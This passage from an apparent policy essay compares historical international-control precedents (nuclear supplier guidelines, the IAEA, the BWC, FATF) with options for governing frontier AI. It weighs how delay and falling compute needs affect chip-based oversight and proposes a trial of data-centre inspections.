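Where governments completed the precedent, it took them anything from five months to nearly 18 years.

| Design | How long the precedent took | Can it start without agreement on the scale of the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | 6 months from a separate proposal to signature | Yes |
| Duty to notify | 5 months from Chernobyl to adoption, using older guidelines | Yes |
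| Supplier club | 18 months from India's test to guidelines; nearly 18 years to safeguards on all of a buyer's activities | Yes, if suppliers have other reasons |
| Certification of countries | 11 years from the founding of the Financial Action Task Force to its first blacklist | Yes |
| Access in return for duties | 4 years for the influenza framework | Yes, but not on strict duties |
| Inspectorate | 3½ years from Eisenhower's speech to the IAEA; about 13 more to full inspections | Among allies, yes; between rivals, probably not |
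| Ban without verification | Almost 6 years from the British draft of 1969 to the BWC's entry into force | Only for uses that tempt nobody much |
| International ownership | Never built | No |

Delay does the most harm to designs that depend on chips. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, a model that takes 32,000 chips today would take about 6,700 after 18 months and 500 after four years. A chip club set up as quickly as the first nuclear guidelines could still watch most of the places able to train such a model. If an inspectorate took as long to set up as the IAEA did, there would be too many of these places for it to watch, though it could still follow the largest training runs of its time.

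Guterres has asked for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that governments could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. On 24 November he told the Security Council that effective cooperation required common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Judging by the Chernobyl conventions, a year is enough to agree on common reporting forms and perhaps shared tests. It is too short to agree on a right to inspect. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to take up the deadline.

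The Chernobyl treaties went through quickly because experts had already written most of their content. Nobody has done the same for inspections of data centres. In 1967 American officials ran a field test in which mock inspectors watched the dismantling of real and fake nuclear warheads. Inspectors with more access were better at spotting the fakes but also learned more secrets. A similar trial at an AI data centre would need only one willing company and one willing government, and it would show how much inspectors have to see for their findings to be reliable.
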